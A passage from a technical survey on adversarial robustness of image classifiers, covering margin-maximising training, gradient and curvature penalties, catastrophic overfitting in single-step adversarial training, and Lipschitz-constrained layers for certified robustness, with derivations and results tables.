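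Training can increase d(x), the distance from x to the nearest boundary point, without differentiating through the search for that point. The logit gap is zero at the nearest boundary point, x + δ*. If a small change to the weights makes the gap there positive, the network classifies that point correctly. It still classifies all closer points correctly, so the nearest boundary point must now be farther away. This argument requires a small enough step and a unique nearest point. Rescaling the logits cannot increase d(x), because a gap of zero stays zero.

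For each correctly classified image, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Run projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly steps in the direction that raises the loss and returns to the budget whenever it leaves it. The starting budget is the distance recorded for this image last time.
2. Search along the direction found for the point where the gap is zero.
3. Record the distance to that point as the image's new budget.
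4. If the distance is below d_max, train on that point with the cross-entropy loss.

Ding and colleagues also train on the unperturbed images. Without this, the loss became so flat that PGD had trouble finding short perturbations.

MMA is thus adversarial training with a separate budget for each image, whereas standard adversarial training uses one budget ε for all images. If ε is smaller than an image's margin, lowering the highest loss within ε of the image raises a lower bound on the margin. If ε is larger, the point with the highest loss lies beyond the boundary, and lowering the loss there may leave the boundary where it is or even bring it closer to the image.

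Two experiments support this analysis. In the first, adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with a fixed ℓ∞ budget of 24/255 produced a network with 11% accuracy on unperturbed images, about what guessing would achieve. Accuracy was 58% when the budget was raised gradually from zero to 24/255 during training. In the second, Ding and colleagues measured the margins of 500 training images. After adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget of 2.5, 38% of the margins were below 0.05, compared with 20% after MMA training.

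The robustness results held up less well under later testing. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which counts an image as robust only if four attacks all fail. The table compares AutoAttack's CIFAR-10 results with those originally reported, in percent. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training with separate loss terms for accuracy and robustness. The ℓ∞ budget is 8/255 (about 0.0314), except for TRADES, where it is 0.031.

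| Training | Unperturbed | Originally reported | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMA | 84.4 | 47.2 | 41.4 |
| Standard adversarial training | 87.1 | 47.0 | 44.0 |
| TRADES | 84.9 | 56.4 | 53.1 |

MMA went from slightly ahead of standard adversarial training to behind it. Much of its apparent robustness depended on the attacker's choice of loss. MMA kept 50.1% accuracy under an attack on the cross-entropy loss, but only 41.7% under an attack on a ratio of logit differences. For standard adversarial training, the two results differed by no more than half a point. Ding and colleagues had checked for gradient masking by running a gradient-free attack on 100 images, but it found no adversarial examples that PGD had missed.

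The results in other settings held up better. On MNIST with a budget of 0.3, MMA's robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 91.4%, compared with 88.5% for standard adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, its robust accuracy hardly changed, but at 66.1% it was the lowest of the five networks tested. Croce and Hein did not attack any networks trained with the loss of Elsayed and colleagues or the cross-Lipschitz penalty.

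### When one margin grows and another shrinks

All images share the same weights, so an update that moves the boundary away from one image may move it towards another. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, measure this effect. Let g be the logit margin as a function of the input, x̂ the boundary point nearest to an image, and θ′ the rate at which training changes the weights θ. The image's margin then grows at the speed

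(∇_θ g(x̂) · θ′) / ‖∇ₓ g(x̂)‖_q.

The numerator is how fast training raises the gap at x̂, and the denominator is the slope there. If an update raises the gap at x̂ by 0.1 and the slope is 10, the boundary moves away by about 0.01. MMA leaves out the division by the slope, so it does not follow the margin's true gradient.

Xu and colleagues took one step of adversarial training on a batch of CIFAR-10 images, starting from either an ordinary network or a partly robust one. In both cases, the boundary moved closer to about 29% of the images that were within 8/255 of it, although the researchers had computed the step from those same images.

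Their method, DyART, minimises the cross-entropy plus λ · h(R), where R is an image's margin and

h(R) = e^(−αR) / α for R < r₀, and 0 otherwise.

The exponential gives more weight to smaller margins, but the effect is slight with the CIFAR-10 settings of α = 3 and r₀ = 16/255. An image with a margin just under r₀ still gets 83% of the weight of an image on the boundary. The cut-off at r₀ probably matters more. To speed up the search, DyART replaces the highest rival logit with a smooth maximum over all rival logits. This moves the boundary slightly closer to the image, so enlarging the approximate margin raises a lower bound on the true margin.

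For images within 4/255 of the boundary of the ordinary network, one step of DyART reduced the share with shrinking margins from 29% to 15%. Xu and colleagues then trained wide 28-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 and used AutoAttack from the start. These are their robust accuracies in percent:

| Training | Unperturbed | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.7 | 71.2 | 53.2 | 16.1 |
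| TRADES | 82.9 | 70.7 | 54.3 | 21.6 |
| MMA | 83.2 | 64.4 | 44.0 | 13.8 |
| GAIRAT | 86.6 | 64.6 | 38.2 | 7.6 |
| DyART | 85.6 | 71.7 | 54.7 | 20.8 |

DyART has roughly the accuracy of adversarial training and the robustness of TRADES. On Tiny ImageNet, it reached 18.0% accuracy under perturbations of up to 8/255, compared with 16.5% for adversarial training, and it was more accurate on unperturbed images. With extra training images from a generative model, its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 reached 63.9%. These gains are modest, but they don't come from testing against a weak attack.

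GAIRAT also favours vulnerable images, but it measures vulnerability by the number of attack steps needed to change the label. Its poor result suggests that favouring vulnerable images helps little when the margin is estimated crudely. The methods compared in *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) still use the same kind of loss, combining a classification loss with a weighted term that enlarges input-space margins.

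Ordinary training with cross-entropy eventually maximises a linear classifier's smallest margin, as a support vector machine does. But Wu and Yu (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness*, found that the average margin falls considerably in the process. A few awkward examples can determine where the boundary runs, reducing the margins of all the others. Wu and Yu therefore add a term to the loss that favours a large average margin.

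### Training on a certified radius

A search for the nearest boundary point gives only an upper bound on the margin. Fazlyab and colleagues instead maximise a lower bound,

R(x) = min over j of (F_c(x) − F_j(x)) / L_cj,

where L_cj is an upper bound on the global Lipschitz constant of the gap between classes c and j. They add a penalty on small values of a smooth version of R to the cross-entropy loss. Training can reduce this penalty by widening the gaps or by lowering the Lipschitz bounds.

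The method needs Lipschitz bounds that are quick to compute and reasonably tight. Fazlyab and colleagues split each ReLU into a linear part, z/2, and a remainder, |z|/2, whose slope is never larger than 1/2 in size. For a network with two weight matrices, this gives the bound

½ · ‖W₂W₁‖ + ½ · ‖W₂‖ · ‖W₁‖,

which is never larger than the product bound. In the |x| network, W₂W₁ is zero and the product bound is 2, so the new bound is 1, which is exact. For their trained MNIST network, the average bound on a gap was 64. Bounding the whole logit vector with the product of layer norms and multiplying by √2 gave 2,760.

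The table shows their results beside the best certified accuracy among the earlier methods they list, in percent:

| Dataset and ℓ2 budget | Method | Unperturbed | PGD attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1.58 | Fazlyab and colleagues | 96.3 | 88.0 | 63.4 |
| MNIST, 1.58 | Best earlier method | 96.3 | 78.2 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | Fazlyab and colleagues | 74.8 | 72.3 | 64.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | Best earlier method | 71.1 | – | 63.8 |
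| Tiny ImageNet, 36/255 | Fazlyab and colleagues | 24.0 | 23.0 | 18.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 36/255 | Best earlier method | 36.9 | 33.3 | 23.4 |

The improvement is large on MNIST but tiny on CIFAR-10, where the earlier method used a much larger network. Fazlyab and colleagues' result on Tiny ImageNet is more than five points below the state of the art, although they call it on par.

The comparison does not include adversarial training. In Croce and Hein's tests, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 88.7% of unperturbed images correctly and 67.7% under an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, which is 3.5 times the budget in the comparison. The 67.7% figure is only as reliable as the attack used to measure it, but the difference from the networks in the comparison shows how much accuracy can be lost by requiring a proof.

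Enlarging margins relative to the Lipschitz constant may also help to detect attacks. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) points out that an attacker with a limited budget cannot move an image far past the boundary. If every gap between two logits has a Lipschitz constant of at most 10 and the budget is 0.14, an adversarial example made from a correctly classified image has a logit margin below 1.4. A detector that rejects every image with a margin below 1.4 would catch all such examples, but it would also reject some ordinary images. Training that enlarges the margins of ordinary images reduces these false alarms, provided that the Lipschitz constant does not grow by the same factor.

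### Margins larger than necessary

Margins can also be too large. If two images of different classes are 0.1 apart, their margins cannot add up to more than 0.1, so a margin of 0.07 for one leaves at most 0.03 for the other. The same conflict arises with images the network has never seen. *Increasing-Margin Adversarial (IMA) Training to Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (2020) describes how accuracy on held-out images typically falls gradually as the allowed margin grows during training, although accuracy on the training images may not change. By then the boundary is far from the training images but on the wrong side of some of the held-out images.

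Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022), in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, found that adversarial training enlarges the margin unnecessarily in certain adversarial directions, and they attribute some of the loss in accuracy to this. They add examples deliberately labelled as a different class to discourage the boundary from moving too far out, and report a notable gain in accuracy without a loss of robustness. *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) gives a similar diagnosis and aims for moderate margins instead of the largest possible ones.

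Researchers disagree about how to treat images near the boundary. DyART and GAIRAT prioritize them because they are the easiest to attack. Other researchers argue that training should use smaller perturbations for these images, or give them less weight, so that the network does better on new images. Which approach is better may depend on why an image is near the boundary, and its distance from the boundary is not enough to determine that. If the image is ambiguous, a large margin may be impossible without misclassifying similar images. If the image is clear but the network has learned it badly, enlarging its margin need not reduce accuracy.

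## What does adversarial training do to smoothness?

Adversarial training makes a network much less sensitive around real images, even though it contains no explicit penalty on slopes. On CIFAR-10, it lowers the estimated local sensitivity about 16-fold. For small perturbation budgets, this happens because training on perturbed inputs is almost the same as penalising the gradient of the loss. At the budgets researchers normally use, curvature also matters, and a network can have small gradients without being very robust.

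### Adversarial training as a gradient penalty

Let ℓ(x) be the loss at a training input and g its gradient with respect to that input. By the dual-norm rule, the worst perturbation δ of size ε in the ℓp norm raises the loss by about ε‖g‖_q. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues apply this to a common form of adversarial training, which gives equal weight to each input and its perturbed copy:

½ · (ℓ(x) + ℓ(x + δ)) ≈ ½ · (ℓ(x) + ℓ(x) + ε‖g‖_q) = ℓ(x) + (ε/2) · ‖g‖_q.

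The result is the ordinary loss plus a penalty of weight ε/2 on the dual norm of the gradient. Training on ℓ∞ perturbations therefore penalises the gradient's ℓ1 norm, and training on ℓ2 perturbations penalises its ℓ2 norm. Drucker and LeCun proposed the ℓ2 penalty in 1991 to improve accuracy on new data. Training on random noise adds only a penalty proportional to the square of the noise's size.

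Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10 support this. At matching strengths, the gradient penalty and training on perturbed images gave nearly the same gradient norms, accuracy and vulnerability. Training with a seven-step PGD attack gave the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability. Hein and Andriushchenko's cross-Lipschitz penalty did clearly worse at high strengths.

### Where the approximation ends

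The attacks on those networks had a budget of only 0.5% of the pixel range. The usual CIFAR-10 budget is 8/255, or 3.1%, which is about six times as large, and the effect of curvature grows with the square of the budget. Suppose the loss has a slope of 10 and a curvature of 1,000 in the direction of the attack. At a budget of 0.005, the slope adds 0.05 to the loss and the curvature adds only 0.0125. At 8/255, the slope adds 0.31 and the curvature adds 0.49, so a gradient penalty would account for less than half of the increase in loss.

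Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, derive a limit for a slightly different attacker, who can make a perturbation v of any size but pays a cost of ‖v‖²/(2s). The number s plays the role of the budget. If the curvature is at most C, the loss minus the cost can reach at most

ℓ(x) + s / (2(1 − sC)) · ‖g‖_q²,

as long as s is smaller than 1/C. The factor in front of the gradient grows without limit as s approaches 1/C. Beyond that point, the gradient at the image no longer limits the damage.

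### Sensitivity under different training methods

Yang and colleagues trained wide 40-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 and searched around each test image for the largest ratio of output change to input change. The table shows the average of these ratios beside accuracies in percent, at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031. The stronger attack targets each wrong class in turn.

| Training | Unperturbed | 10-step attack | Stronger attack | Sensitivity |
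|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 425.7 |
| Gradient regularisation | 80.7 | 21.3 | 19.2 | 28.5 |
| Local linearity regularisation | 91.4 | 22.1 | 14.6 | 94.7 |
| Adversarial training | 83.5 | 43.5 | 42.1 | 26.2 |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 85.0 | 43.7 | 42.2 | 28.0 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.5 | 48.6 | 46.1 | 13.1 |

These robust accuracies are of historical interest only. The best network on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack, reaches 73.7% at a budget of 8/255, after training with 300 million synthetic images. Another network scored 75.3% under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to its design reduced this to 73.1%. Bunzel (2026) notes in *VanillaBench* that the newest network on the RobustBench leaderboard dates from 2024, so progress there seems to have stalled.

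TRADES trains on the sum

ℓ(f(x), y) + β · max D(f(x), f(x′)),

where y is the correct label, D measures how much two predictions differ, and the maximum is over all x′ within the budget. The label appears only in the first term. If the network misclassifies an image, the second term rewards it for giving the same wrong answer everywhere nearby, whereas standard adversarial training pushes the whole neighbourhood towards the correct label. The number β sets how much a constant prediction counts relative to a correct one.

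Raising β makes the network smoother, but with diminishing returns. On Restricted ImageNet, raising β from 1 to 6 lowered the sensitivity from 2,145 to 201, but robust accuracy rose only from 79.9% to 82.1%, and accuracy on unperturbed images fell by more than three points. Part of the drop in sensitivity may be only a change of scale, because the second term compares probabilities and a network can reduce it by shrinking all its logits.

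The ratios come from a search, so they may be too low. Xu and Sivaranjani instead compared an ordinary network with one trained with a penalty on its Jacobian, using guaranteed upper bounds. For every region size from 1/256 to 1/2, the penalised network had a smaller bound on its local Lipschitz constant, and attacks on it succeeded less often. This supports the general pattern, although neither network was adversarially trained.

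### Small gradients, little robustness

The table shows that networks trained with gradient regularisation are almost as smooth as adversarially trained ones but have half their robust accuracy.

Small logit margins or above-average sensitivity around some images could explain this. At a sensitivity of 28.5, a perturbation of 0.031 can change the gap between two logits by at most 0.88. Yet the ten-step attack fooled the network on 59% of the test images, all of which it had classified correctly before. Each of these images must have had a logit margin below 0.88, or the network must have been more sensitive than average near it. Yang and colleagues report neither the margins nor how much the sensitivity varies between images, so we can't tell from the table which explanation applies. Small margins are plausible because this network fitted only 94.9% of its training images, compared with 99.8%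 for the adversarially trained one.

Finlay and Oberman, whose method Yang and colleagues used, had shown why a small gradient is not enough. Take g to be the gradient of the logit gap this time, m the logit margin, and ω(ε) the largest error of the linear approximation within the budget. An image is safe if

ε · ‖g‖_q + ω(ε) < m.

A penalty on the gradient shrinks only the first term. By itself, it does not stop m from shrinking or ω(ε) from growing.

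Finlay and Oberman nevertheless found their method competitive with adversarial training. They estimate the slope by comparing the loss at the image with the loss a short step away. This saves computation and, in their experiments, kept ω(ε) small. Against ℓ∞ attacks they penalise the ℓ1 norm of the gradient, as the dual-norm rule requires, whereas the formula Yang and colleagues give uses the ℓ2 norm. The weak result in the table may therefore be due as much to the choice of norm or settings as to the idea of penalising the slope.

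The activation function also matters. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, penalised the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient in a Swin transformer, a vision network with smooth activations. These are its accuracies on ImageNet under AutoAttack, in percent:

| Training | Unperturbed | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | 77.8 | 72.0 | 66.2 | 51.6 |
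| Adversarial training | 77.2 | 72.5 | 67.4 | 56.1 |

The penalised network never saw a perturbed image, and its training took 63% of the time per batch. It falls further behind as the budget grows, which is what one would expect if the penalty controls only the first-order effect. (The adversarial training used a budget of 4/255 throughout, so a network trained for smaller budgets might have done better in the other columns.)

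The same penalty failed on a ResNet-50 with ReLUs. The network's accuracy on unperturbed images fell sharply during training, and its robust accuracy hardly rose. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues replaced the ReLUs with GELU, a smooth activation, the penalty worked about as well as adversarial training. It probably failed with ReLUs because flattening the linear piece that contains an image doesn't necessarily flatten the neighbouring pieces.

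A small loss gradient can be a misleading sign of robustness. In measurements on public ImageNet networks, the gradient's average ℓ1 norm was 3,892 for an ordinary Swin transformer and 37 for an adversarially trained one. But for an ordinary ResNet-50, the average was only 0.03 on the 0.25% of images where a ten-step attack failed, and AutoAttack reduced that network's accuracy to zero. Those gradients were probably tiny because the loss was saturated, as in defensive distillation.

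### Curvature

The curvature of a function is the rate at which its slope changes. As in the extension of CLEVER, a limit on curvature gives a radius within which a logit gap stays positive. For a gap of m, with slope g at the image and curvature of at most C, the radius is

r = (−g + √(g² + 2Cm)) / C.

With a gap of 4 and a slope of 5, the radius is 0.80 if the function is linear, 0.43 if C = 20 and 0.18 if C = 200. CLEVER's extension estimates C by sampling. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2024) instead computes a guaranteed upper bound on C, and shows that the resulting radius exceeds the Lipschitz-based one whenever the curvature is small enough. In this example, if the gap's Lipschitz constant is 10, the Lipschitz-based radius is 0.4, and the curvature-based radius is larger for any C below 25.

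Entesari and colleagues compute the bound on C layer by layer from each layer's Lipschitz constant. In the ℓ2 norm, one of these constants is squared, so loose constants make the bound even looser. The bound also requires smooth activations, which excludes ReLU because its slope jumps at zero.

Adversarial training reduces curvature as well as slope, and this observation led to methods that target curvature directly. Local linearity regularisation, which Qin and colleagues proposed in 2019, looks for the perturbation within the budget at which the linear approximation of the loss is worst. It then penalises both the error of the approximation there, γ, and the change that the approximation predicts. The two penalties make sense together because, for any perturbation δ within the budget,

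ℓ(x + δ) ≤ ℓ(x) + |g · δ| + γ.

Yang and colleagues found only 22.1% robust accuracy for local linearity regularisation, and 14.6% under the stronger attack, but they used their own implementation. On RobustBench, the network that Qin and colleagues trained scores 52.8% under AutoAttack, almost the same as the original TRADES network with 53.1%. The low results in the table therefore reflect Yang and colleagues' implementation more than the method.

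CURE (Moosavi-Dezfooli et al., 2019) trains a network without adversarial examples. It penalises the curvature of the loss by limiting how much the gradient changes over a short step. CURE reaches 38.5% robust accuracy on RobustBench with an 18-layer network, while single-step adversarial training reaches 43.2% with a similar network. Penalising curvature therefore achieves much, but not all, of the robustness of adversarial training.

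The architecture can also limit curvature. Entesari and colleagues describe a 2022 design by Srinivas and colleagues that combines smooth activations with batch normalisation layers with bounded Lipschitz constants. The design improved robustness in experiments but does not guarantee it.

### Why single-step training can suddenly fail

Computing a multi-step attack for every batch is slow, so many researchers train with the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step. That step would be the strongest possible attack if the loss were linear within the perturbation budget. Training often works well for a while before the network loses nearly all its robustness to multi-step attacks, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting.

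Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded such a failure in a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under a ten-step attack fell from 45% to 0.5% within a single pass through the data. In a second run with more frequent measurements, most of the drop took about 75 batches. These are the values before and after the 100 batches in which the failure occurred:

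| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unperturbed images | 73% | 80% |
| Accuracy under a ten-step attack | 44% | 11% |
| Cosine between single-step and multi-step directions | 0.82 | 0.00 |

The cosine measures how similar the two attacks' directions are. In a linear function the directions would be identical, so a cosine of zero means that the gradient at the image is no longer a useful guide to the rest of the budget. The cosine started to decline 200 to 300 batches before robustness collapsed, but measuring it once per pass through the data would miss this warning.

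The single step can stop working because of curvature. Suppose the loss rises from the image with a slope of 10 but bends downwards with a curvature of 640. It peaks about halfway through a budget of 8/255, at 0.08 above its value at the image, and returns to that value by the end. The single step jumps over the peak, so training on the point where it lands does not lower the peak. A multi-step attack with smaller steps can still find it. The network has reduced the single-step loss by bending the function, and the equivalence with a gradient penalty no longer holds.

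*SORA* (2026) gives essentially this explanation and adds that training on overshot examples can distort the loss further. It estimates the curvature during training and adjusts the step size accordingly. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that the loss tends to become locally convex as networks train, even with ReLUs. A convex loss cannot fall after it has started to rise, so a single step could not overshoot. If both accounts are right, the loss must not be convex along the attack direction when training fails.

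Pan explains why the failure lasts once curvature has produced it. He compared the network's weights after the failure with a running average of its weights, which was still robust. Moving from the average to the current weights changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69% to 77% of the robustness, so minimizing the training loss does almost nothing to bring the network back to robust weights.

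A weak test can also miss the failure. After the collapse, accuracy under a three-step attack rose to 86%, a clear case of gradient masking. Images with the smallest logit margins lost robustness first, and the order in which images lost it was partly the same in an independent run (rank correlation 0.48).

Pan's remedy is to reset the weights to their running average whenever robustness on held-out images drops. He also penalizes differences between the logits of clean and perturbed images. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs with these penalties alone collapsed. With the reset added, none did, and robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.5%. The reset did not prevent collapse in plain single-step training, where the average eventually drifts too.

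### Training images and test images

Adversarial training makes a network much more robust around its training images than around new ones. Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network resisted the ten-step attack on 93.5% of training images but only 43.5% of test images. They measured sensitivity only at test images, but Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that after adversarial training, loss gradients are still much larger at test images than at training images. The smoothness gained from adversarial training is therefore partly specific to the training set.

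A small Lipschitz constant does not rule out such a gap. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, consider a function with Lipschitz constant L that fits noisy training labels exactly. A perturbation of length ρ raises its squared loss on a training example to at most (Lρ)², but no function can have an average loss on new data below the variance of the label noise, σ². The gap between robust test loss and robust training loss is therefore at least σ² − (Lρ)². With σ² = 0.25 and Lρ = 0.2, it is at least 0.21, and a smoother function would raise this minimum. However, CIFAR-10 has few wrong labels, so label noise can hardly explain a 50-point gap.

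Yang and colleagues tried to narrow the gap with dropout. The table shows values without and with dropout, using the ten-step attack:

| Dataset and training | Sensitivity | Robust accuracy, % | Gap between training and test, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, adversarial training | 16.5 → 11.7 | 54.2 → 57.9 | 25.7 → 6.5 |
| SVHN, TRADES, β = 6 | 5.2 → 3.3 | 58.1 → 63.2 | 23.9 → 6.0 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 26.2 → 31.6 | 43.5 → 43.1 | 49.9 → 44.1 |
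| CIFAR-10, TRADES, β = 6 | 13.1 → 8.1 | 48.6 → 52.3 | 42.7 → 26.5 |

Dropout narrowed the gap in every case, but it did not always make the network smoother. With standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, dropout raised sensitivity by a fifth and slightly lowered robust accuracy, so the smaller gap came entirely from lower robustness on the training images. With TRADES, it lowered sensitivity and raised robust accuracy on both datasets. Each setting was run only once, so the small differences may be due to chance, but the improvements with TRADES are probably too large and consistent for that.

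## What happens when a small Lipschitz constant is enforced?

Researchers can enforce a small Lipschitz constant with a penalty or through the design of the layers. This makes robustness provable but lowers accuracy. The best CIFAR-10 network from Hu and colleagues labels 92.7% of unperturbed images correctly and has a certified accuracy of 81.7% for ℓ2 perturbations of up to 36/255. On ImageNet, the figures are 57.0% and 41.2%. In the most direct comparison on CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network withstood attacks better than constrained networks of equal accuracy, but its robustness was not proven.

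### Soft penalties

A layer that multiplies by a matrix W is 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ2 norm if no singular value of W exceeds 1. Parseval networks, which Cisse and colleagues introduced in 2017, aim for singular values of exactly 1, so that each layer preserves lengths. For each weight matrix, they add to the loss

(β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖²,

where the norm squared is the sum of the squared entries. The penalty is zero when the columns of W are perpendicular and have length 1.

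Brau and colleagues note that, with the right step size, a gradient step on this penalty is also a step of a classical algorithm for making a matrix orthogonal. It changes each singular value σ to σ(3 − σ²)/2, so 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. But there is time for only a few such steps per training update, and the classification loss moves the weights in other directions. The singular values therefore end up near 1 but aren't guaranteed to stay below it. If fifty layers each have a norm of 1.05, the product bound on the network's Lipschitz constant is still 11.5. Some norm penalties also leave robustness unchanged.

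### Putting the certificate into the loss

To be certified at budget ε, an input must have a logit margin greater than √2 · L · ε. Lipschitz-margin training (Tsuzuku et al.) builds this requirement into the loss. In its simplest form, it adds √2 · L · ε to the logit of every wrong class before computing the cross-entropy.

Suppose there are two classes, the margin is 4 and ε is 0.1. With L = 10, the wrong class's logit rises by 1.41, which leaves a margin of 2.59 and a loss of 0.07. With L = 30, it rises by 4.24, so the margin becomes negative and the loss increases to 0.82. Training can therefore lower the loss by reducing L as well as by widening the margin. Scaling up all the logits does not help an uncertified input, because the amount added to the wrong class's logit grows in proportion.

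GloRo, which Leino and colleagues proposed in 2021, adds a "not certified" class instead. Its logit is the second-highest class logit plus √2 · L · ε, so it is the largest exactly when the certificate fails. With class logits of 6 and 2 and L = 10, the extra logit is 3.41 at ε = 0.1, and the input is certified. At ε = 0.3 it is 6.24, and the network abstains. Training uses ordinary cross-entropy over the original classes and the extra one.

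Both methods use bounds built from layer norms, which can be extremely loose in ordinary networks, but training can tighten them. Leino and colleagues found that the product bound became tight in networks trained this way. Kuang and colleagues suggest that this happens because many different weights compute nearly the same function, so a penalty can reduce the product while hardly changing the function. They proved that, for linear networks that compute the identity, the weights with the smallest product make the bound exact, but they have no such proof for nonlinear networks.

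In an MNIST experiment, Kuang and colleagues penalised the product bound and adjusted the penalty's weight until the bound met a target. At a target of 100, a ReLU network trained this way reached a training loss of 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, compared with 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ for Sandwich layers, a more elaborate design based on semidefinite conditions. At a target of 10, the ReLU network's loss was about 11 times that of the best method. When they replaced each ReLU with a cosine and a sine, the penalty gave the lowest loss at seven of the ten targets. But test accuracy was between 98.05% and 98.79% for every method, and they did not measure how tight the bounds were.

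A certificate can also be wrong because of errors in the program that computes L. The power method approaches the spectral norm from below, so stopping it early gives a value of L that is too small and a certified radius that is too large. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues found exploitable errors in GloRo's reference code while building a formally verified certifier. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at ε = 1.58, although attacks found adversarial examples within that distance.

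### What ReLU networks cannot express

A ReLU network can compute |x| only if the product of its layers' ℓ∞ norms is at least 2, even though the Lipschitz constant of |x| is 1. ReLU networks whose product is at most k therefore cannot express every k-Lipschitz function. If training caps the product, the network has to approximate the functions it cannot express with flatter ones.

Huster and colleagues saw signs of this when they penalised the product of the layer norms in an MNIST network with 500 hidden units. A moderate penalty enlarged the certified radii, but stronger ones reduced accuracy and eventually stopped improving the certificates. The same happened on the training images, so the network was underfitting. Adding layers helped only slightly. A tighter bound that treats two layers together gave better results. The network trained with it learned a function that bent more than is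 possible for any network with the same product bound.

Huster and colleagues extend their limit to the ℓ2 norm by assuming that a matrix's spectral norm never exceeds its ℓ∞ norm. This is false for the first layer of their own |x| network, the column (1, −1), which has an ℓ∞ norm of 1 and a spectral norm of √2. Their conclusion still holds for |x|, by an argument similar to that of Anil and colleagues (2019). Suppose every layer has a spectral norm of at most 1 and the network computes |x|. The slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero, so a small step in x must keep its full length through every layer. A ReLU that is off removes its unit's component of the step, so every unit with a nonzero component must be on, whether x is positive or negative. The slope is then the product of the weight matrices, which is the same for every x, so the network can compute only a straight line and not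 |x|.

Anil and colleagues removed this obstacle with activations that sort their inputs. The simplest, MaxMin, takes units in pairs and outputs the larger value first. Because sorting only reorders values, a small change in the input keeps its length, and so does the gradient passing back through the activation. To compute |x|, the first layer turns x into (x/√2, −x/√2), MaxMin turns this into (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2), and a last layer with weights (1/√2, −1/√2) outputs |x|. Both weight matrices have spectral norm 1, so the product bound is 1, which is exactly the Lipschitz constant of |x|.

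Sorting networks can approximate every single-output 1-Lipschitz function under suitable weight limits. The proof uses ℓ∞ limits on the weights, and Brau and colleagues caution that it does not carry over directly to spectral norms. They also cite a 2025 proof by Murari and colleagues that 1-Lipschitz ReLU networks can approximate the same functions if they include residual connections.

### A layer that is 1-Lipschitz by construction

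The convex potential layer (CPL), which Meunier and colleagues introduced in 2022, shows how a residual connection helps. It computes

h(x) = x − (2/‖W‖²) · W · ReLU(Wᵀx + b),

where ‖W‖ is the spectral norm. Training can choose any nonzero matrix W and any b, and the layer is always 1-Lipschitz. To see why, take its Jacobian,

J = I − (2/‖W‖²) · W D Wᵀ,

where the diagonal matrix D again marks which units are on. For a vector v of length 1, the number vᵀW D Wᵀv is the sum of the squared entries of Wᵀv over the units that are on. It is therefore at least 0 and at most ‖W‖². The eigenvalues of J lie between 1 − 2 = −1 and 1. J is symmetric, so its spectral norm is at most 1, whichever units are on. One can stack any number of such layers without raising the bound.

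With a single unit, W = 1 and b = 0, the layer computes x − 2 · ReLU(x), which is −|x|. The residual connection bypasses the ReLU, so a step in the input keeps its length even when the unit is off.

Two related designs change how the layer controls its weights:

- SLL replaces ‖W‖² with a separate number for each unit, which it calculates from the entries of WᵀW. It doesn't need the power method.
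- Sandwich places one matrix before the ReLU and another after it, and limits them jointly. It is based on the same slope inequalities as LipSDP.

Other designs use orthogonal matrices, which preserve every length. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, build one from a free matrix V with fewer columns than rows:

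W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

This matrix reverses every vector in the span of V's columns and leaves vectors perpendicular to them unchanged. For convolutions, Lai and colleagues apply the formula separately at each frequency after a Fourier transform. The formula is exact, whereas some earlier orthogonal layers relied on approximations that could let the Lipschitz constant exceed 1.

In LipNeXt, Hu and colleagues avoid convolutions. They proved that a single-channel convolution that wraps around at the image's edges preserves all lengths only if it shifts the image, with or without a change of sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one position and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Each training step rotates these matrices instead of adding to them, so they stay nearly orthogonal, and a correction after each pass through the data removes the accumulated error. This method takes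 little enough computation to train networks with billions of parameters. But LipNeXt also trains in low-precision arithmetic, and Brau and colleagues warn that the validity of its certificates then depends on rounding throughout the process.

### Accuracy, robustness and temperature

Dividing the logits of any network by its Lipschitz constant gives a 1-Lipschitz function that predicts the same labels. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Pay attention to your loss* that the constraint does not limit which decision boundaries a classifier can have. To demonstrate this, they trained a 1-Lipschitz network to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with random labels.

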